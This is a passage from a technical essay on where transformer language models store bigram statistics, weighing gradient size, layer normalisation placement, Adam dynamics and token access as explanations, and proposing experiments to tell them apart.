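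Arguments for the opposite conclusion are also incomplete. In *SpanNorm*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that Post-LN gradients fall by a factor of $\sigma^2$ per layer, where $\sigma > 1$ is the standard deviation before each normalisation. This factor, like the one from Xiong and colleagues, leaves out the gradient that returns through each sublayer. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) gives only a condition under which the normalisation part of the gradient shrinks geometrically, and does not test whether real models meet it.

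Shleifer and colleagues' measurement is the better guide for language models because it comes from a language model during training. But it covers only one model, so anyone predicting where a Post-LN model stores bigram statistics should first measure that model's gradients.

### Equal steps with unequal effects

The best defence of the gradient explanation is that moving two layers by the same distance need not change the model's predictions equally. To a first approximation, a layer's update changes the loss by the sum of each weight's gradient times its movement. If there is no noise, Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$, which gives:

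$$\text{gradient descent: } \Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\eta\sum_i g_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\eta\sum_i |g_i|$$

A layer whose gradient is three times as large as another's lowers the loss nine times as much per step under gradient descent, but only three times as much under Adam, because Adam equalises how far the layers move.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of amplification gives the same result from the forward direction. They asked how much the output of a model with $N$ sublayers changes if every sublayer's weights change by a random amount of the same size. With random weights, their Theorem 2 estimates:

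$$\text{Var}[\text{output change}] \approx C\sum_{k=1}^{N}\beta_k^2$$

Here $\beta_k^2$ is the share of the stream that comes from sublayer $k$'s output just after the model adds it, and $C$ is a constant. In a Pre-LN model with negligible embeddings, this share is $1/k$. In a 12-layer model of this kind, the first MLP (sublayer 2) accounts for 13% of the change in output, and the last MLP (sublayer 24) for 1.1%. The ratio between them is 12, and its square root is 3.5, the same as the gradient ratio calculated earlier for negligible embeddings. In a Post-LN model the share is the same for every sublayer, so each accounts for 4.2%.

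The theorem predicts that the total change grows with the logarithm of depth in Pre-LN models and in proportion to depth in Post-LN models. Both predictions fitted experiments with random changes almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), but the fit was looser when Liu and colleagues used real Adam updates ($R^2 = 0.75$). Real updates are not random, so the percentages for individual MLPs are only a rough guide.

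A larger effect on the output doesn't mean more storage, since an early MLP could affect the output more than a later one even if both stored equally detailed bigram tables. In the example with equal variances, 88% of the first MLP's gradient signal came back through later sublayers, so much of the extra effect of changing that MLP comes from changing what later layers compute.

The mask search would probably still pick the early one. It keeps weights according to how much they lower the bigram cross-entropy, and gradient size can matter even under Adam because of the search's sparsity penalty. So gradient size could affect where the search finds bigram weights even if it didn't affect where training put them.

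Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Function-Space Learning Rates*, show how to measure these effects instead of deriving them. For each weight matrix, they estimate how much its latest update changed the model's output scores. Computing this exactly would take a backward pass for every score. Instead, they multiply each score by a random number, add up the results, and take the gradient of the total, which gives an estimate with one extra backward pass. Doing this every 100 steps is enough to follow a whole training run.

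Milsom and colleagues' base transformer has only two layers, too few to compare the first MLP with a range of later ones. But their method can also control training, including in deeper models, by adjusting each matrix's learning rate until its updates have a chosen effect on the output. Researchers could use it to train a 12-layer model in which every MLP's updates change the output equally. If the bigram statistics still ended up in the first MLP, a larger effect on the output could not be the reason. Such an experiment would probably worsen performance somewhat, because Milsom and colleagues found that simple hand-chosen targets gave a higher training loss than targets measured in an ordinary model.

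### Clipping, Adam's small constant and noise

Two details of ordinary training do depend on absolute gradient size. One is Adam's constant $\epsilon$. The table shows how far Adam moves a weight, as a fraction of the learning rate, when the weight's gradient is steady and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$.

| Gradient | Step | Step with three times the gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
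| $10^{-7}$ | 0.909 | 0.968 | 1.06 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.091 | 0.231 | 2.54 |

Gradient size matters only for weights whose gradients are close to $\epsilon$ or below it. In a model with a billion weights and a total gradient norm of 1, the root-mean-square gradient per weight is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 3,000 times $\epsilon$. Individual weights can have far smaller gradients, but a threefold difference in gradient size between layers would rarely have much effect on their steps.

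The other detail, gradient clipping, gives early layers no advantage. When the norm of all gradients together exceeds a threshold, commonly 1, the training software multiplies every layer's gradients by the same number to bring the norm down to the threshold. Large gradients in the first layer can trigger this, but if one layer's gradients were three times another's before clipping, they still are afterwards, and Adam cancels the difference as before.

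Noise could matter more. Each training step uses a small batch of text, so a weight's gradient varies around its average. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates Adam's step into a direction, which comes from the gradient's sign, and a size, which depends on how variable the gradient is relative to its average. If the average gradient is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $s_g$, a weight moves per step by about:

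$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s_g^2}}$$

A weight whose gradient noise $s_g$ is ten times its average gradient $\mu$ moves at about 10% of the learning rate, and one whose noise is three times its average moves at about 32%. Multiplying both $\mu$ and $s_g$ by the same factor doesn't change these percentages.

The first MLP may have an advantage when it learns bigrams. In Pythia, its hidden activations for "fish" are identical at every occurrence, so the gradient for its output weights varies between occurrences only with the error signal. In a later MLP, the activations also vary with context. Chen, Bruna and Bietti showed that the same kind of consistency lets feed-forward layers learn such associations before attention does.

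But the error signal may be noisier in the first layer, since most of it arrives through later layers whose behaviour depends on context. None of these studies compares gradient noise in the first MLP with gradient noise in later ones. If the first MLP's gradients are less noisy, the likely cause is its easy access to the current token rather than the size of its gradients.

### Which layers learn fastest

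If early layers had an advantage in training, they might reach their final form sooner. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018) cites an earlier finding by Raghu and colleagues that lower layers converge to their final representations before higher ones. But in the language models of the 2018 study, the lower layers first learned features that many kinds of predictive model share and later lost them, so the layers didn't simply settle from the bottom up. This resembles Pythia's bigram subnetworks, which become harder to extract late in training.

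Early convergence is also weak evidence about how much a layer learns. A layer with little to learn can converge quickly, and a layer that takes other layers' outputs as input may have to keep adjusting until those layers converge.

*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measures each layer's contribution more directly, with a method called loss change allocation. At every training step, it multiplies each weight's gradient by the distance the weight moved, then adds up the results for a layer:

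$$\text{LCA}_l = \sum_t \sum_{w \in l} \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,\big(w_{t+1} - w_t\big)$$

A negative total means the layer's changes lowered the loss. In the encoder, the first and last layers contributed most. In the decoder, which predicts the next token, higher layers contributed more, and this tended to hold throughout training.

The decoder result contradicts any general rule that early layers do most of the learning, but not necessarily the gradient explanation. Translation models of that period often used Post-LN, and Post-LN decoders have larger gradients in their later layers, so under the gradient explanation those layers should contribute more. The same measurement on a Pre-LN language model would be more useful.

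It could also measure how much each layer's training brought the model closer to bigram predictions, if researchers replaced $\mathcal{L}$ in the formula with the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the bigram table. The model would be trained as usual, so no mask or sparsity penalty could bias the result. Pythia's saved checkpoints would allow a rough version, though they are too far apart to follow each step.

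In *B2T Connection* (2022), Takase, Kiyono and colleagues make an argument similar to Chang and Bergen's. They found smaller gradients in the higher layers of an 18-layer Pre-LN translation model, and inferred that those layers don't need to change much from their initial weights and are therefore less effective. As evidence, they showed that the early layers' outputs in a six-layer Pre-LN model already resemble the final output, and do so more closely than in a Post-LN model.

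A Pre-LN stream is already large by the time it reaches the higher layers, so even a well-trained sublayer changes its direction only slightly. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the higher layers' weights stayed close to their initial values. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, at least for attention, and found similar distances despite unequal gradients.

*Tending Towards Stability* (2024) compares Pythia models of different sizes and reports that layers' activations approach their final state faster and more steadily in larger models. Faster convergence correlated with a higher proportional effective rank, roughly the share of available directions that a matrix uses. For the gradients of MLP layers, this correlation was strong in models up to 1.4 billion parameters. Multiplying a gradient by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank, so this correlation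 doesn't concern gradient size. It is only a correlation and doesn't explain why one layer would learn bigrams before another.

### What each explanation predicts

The three proposed causes lead to different predictions when the model's design or training changes. The table gives the expected location of bigram weights if each cause acted alone.

| Model | Gradient size | Access to the current token | Next-token loss |
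|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | First MLP | First MLP | No particular layer |
| Post-LN | Later MLPs, if gradients are larger there | First MLP, more strongly than in Pre-LN | No particular layer |
| Peri-LN | More even, if gradients are level | First MLP | No particular layer |
| Pre-LN with masked-token training | First MLP, if the gradient slope is the same | First MLP | Little bigram information in any layer |
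| Pre-LN with random weights | First MLP | First MLP | No particular layer, but the search supplies a similar loss |

Next-token loss explains why a model learns bigram statistics, but not why it stores them in a particular layer, so Chang and Bergen's explanation also draws on the architecture.

Post-LN models give the clearest contrast between the first two explanations, which predict opposite changes there. Access to the embedding falls much faster with depth in Post-LN than in Pre-LN, because every normalisation shrinks what is already in the stream. If the embedding and every sublayer's output have a variance of 1, the embedding makes up half the variance of the first MLP's input in both designs. Its share in the second layer's MLP is 1/4 in Pre-LN and 1/8 in Post-LN, and by the sixth layer it is 8% in Pre-LN and 0.05% in Post-LN. Later Post-LN layers can still identify the token from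 what earlier sublayers added to the stream, but they have almost no direct access to the embedding. If access matters most, token-level statistics should be more concentrated in the first MLP in Post-LN models.

The result for random weights fits all three explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. At initialisation, a Pre-LN model already has larger gradients in its early layers, the first MLP already receives the clearest signal about the current token, and the search itself trains the mask on bigram predictions. The result does rule out the idea that the concentration comes only from training the model, because it is already present at step zero.

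Running the search on a masked-token model would help separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the other two causes. A comparison with a Post-LN model would need more care. The search might favour later layers because their mask scores received larger gradients, even if the model stored its bigram statistics in the first MLP. Keeping the same number of weights in every layer, or tracking each layer's contribution during training, would avoid this problem.

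### The nearest evidence from other designs

Nobody seems to have published a search for bigram subnetworks in a Post-LN or Peri-LN model. All eight models Chang and Bergen studied are Pre-LN. Suitable models for such a search include Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise their sublayers' outputs, and the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which uses Post-LN. The larger and smaller OPT models use Pre-LN.

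The closest study, *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, is about memorised labels. Singhal and Kim (2025) trained seven Pre-LN and six Post-LN models on three text and three image classification datasets. They gave 1% of the training examples a wrong label and trained each model until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. They then trained versions that kept the layer normalisations but not their learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

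In Pre-LN models, removing these parameters lowered accuracy on new examples, but the models still memorised many of the wrong labels. In Post-LN models, accuracy hardly changed, memorisation fell, and the models often gave the mislabelled examples their correct labels. When Singhal and Kim removed the parameters from only the early, middle or later layers, removing them from the early layers had the largest effect in both designs.

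They also measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each normalisation's input, and found larger gradients in early layers in both designs. In Pre-LN models, the gradients were almost negligible in every layer except the first. In Post-LN models, they declined gradually with depth. All the Post-LN models were text encoders such as BERT, so the Post-LN result agrees with Liu and colleagues' theorem about encoders and doesn't contradict what Shleifer and colleagues measured in a language model.

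Singhal and Kim explain the pattern with a proof that the upper bound on the gradient is higher for earlier layers. A higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient, so the measurements are better support than the proof.

The location of the largest gradients was not enough to predict what removing the early parameters would do. In both Post-LN and Pre-LN models, the early layers had the largest gradients and the greatest influence, which seems to support the gradient explanation. But removing their parameters reduced memorisation in Post-LN models and mainly damaged learning in Pre-LN models, where the gradients were even more concentrated in the first layer.

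The experiment also doesn't locate the memorised labels. A model trained without certain normalisation parameters may learn differently in every layer, so a change in memorisation could come from weights far from the ones removed. A wrong label attached to a single sentence or image is also very different from a bigram statistic, which reflects thousands of training examples and lets a model predict the next token from the current one alone. A model might well store the two in different places, even if gradient size influenced both.
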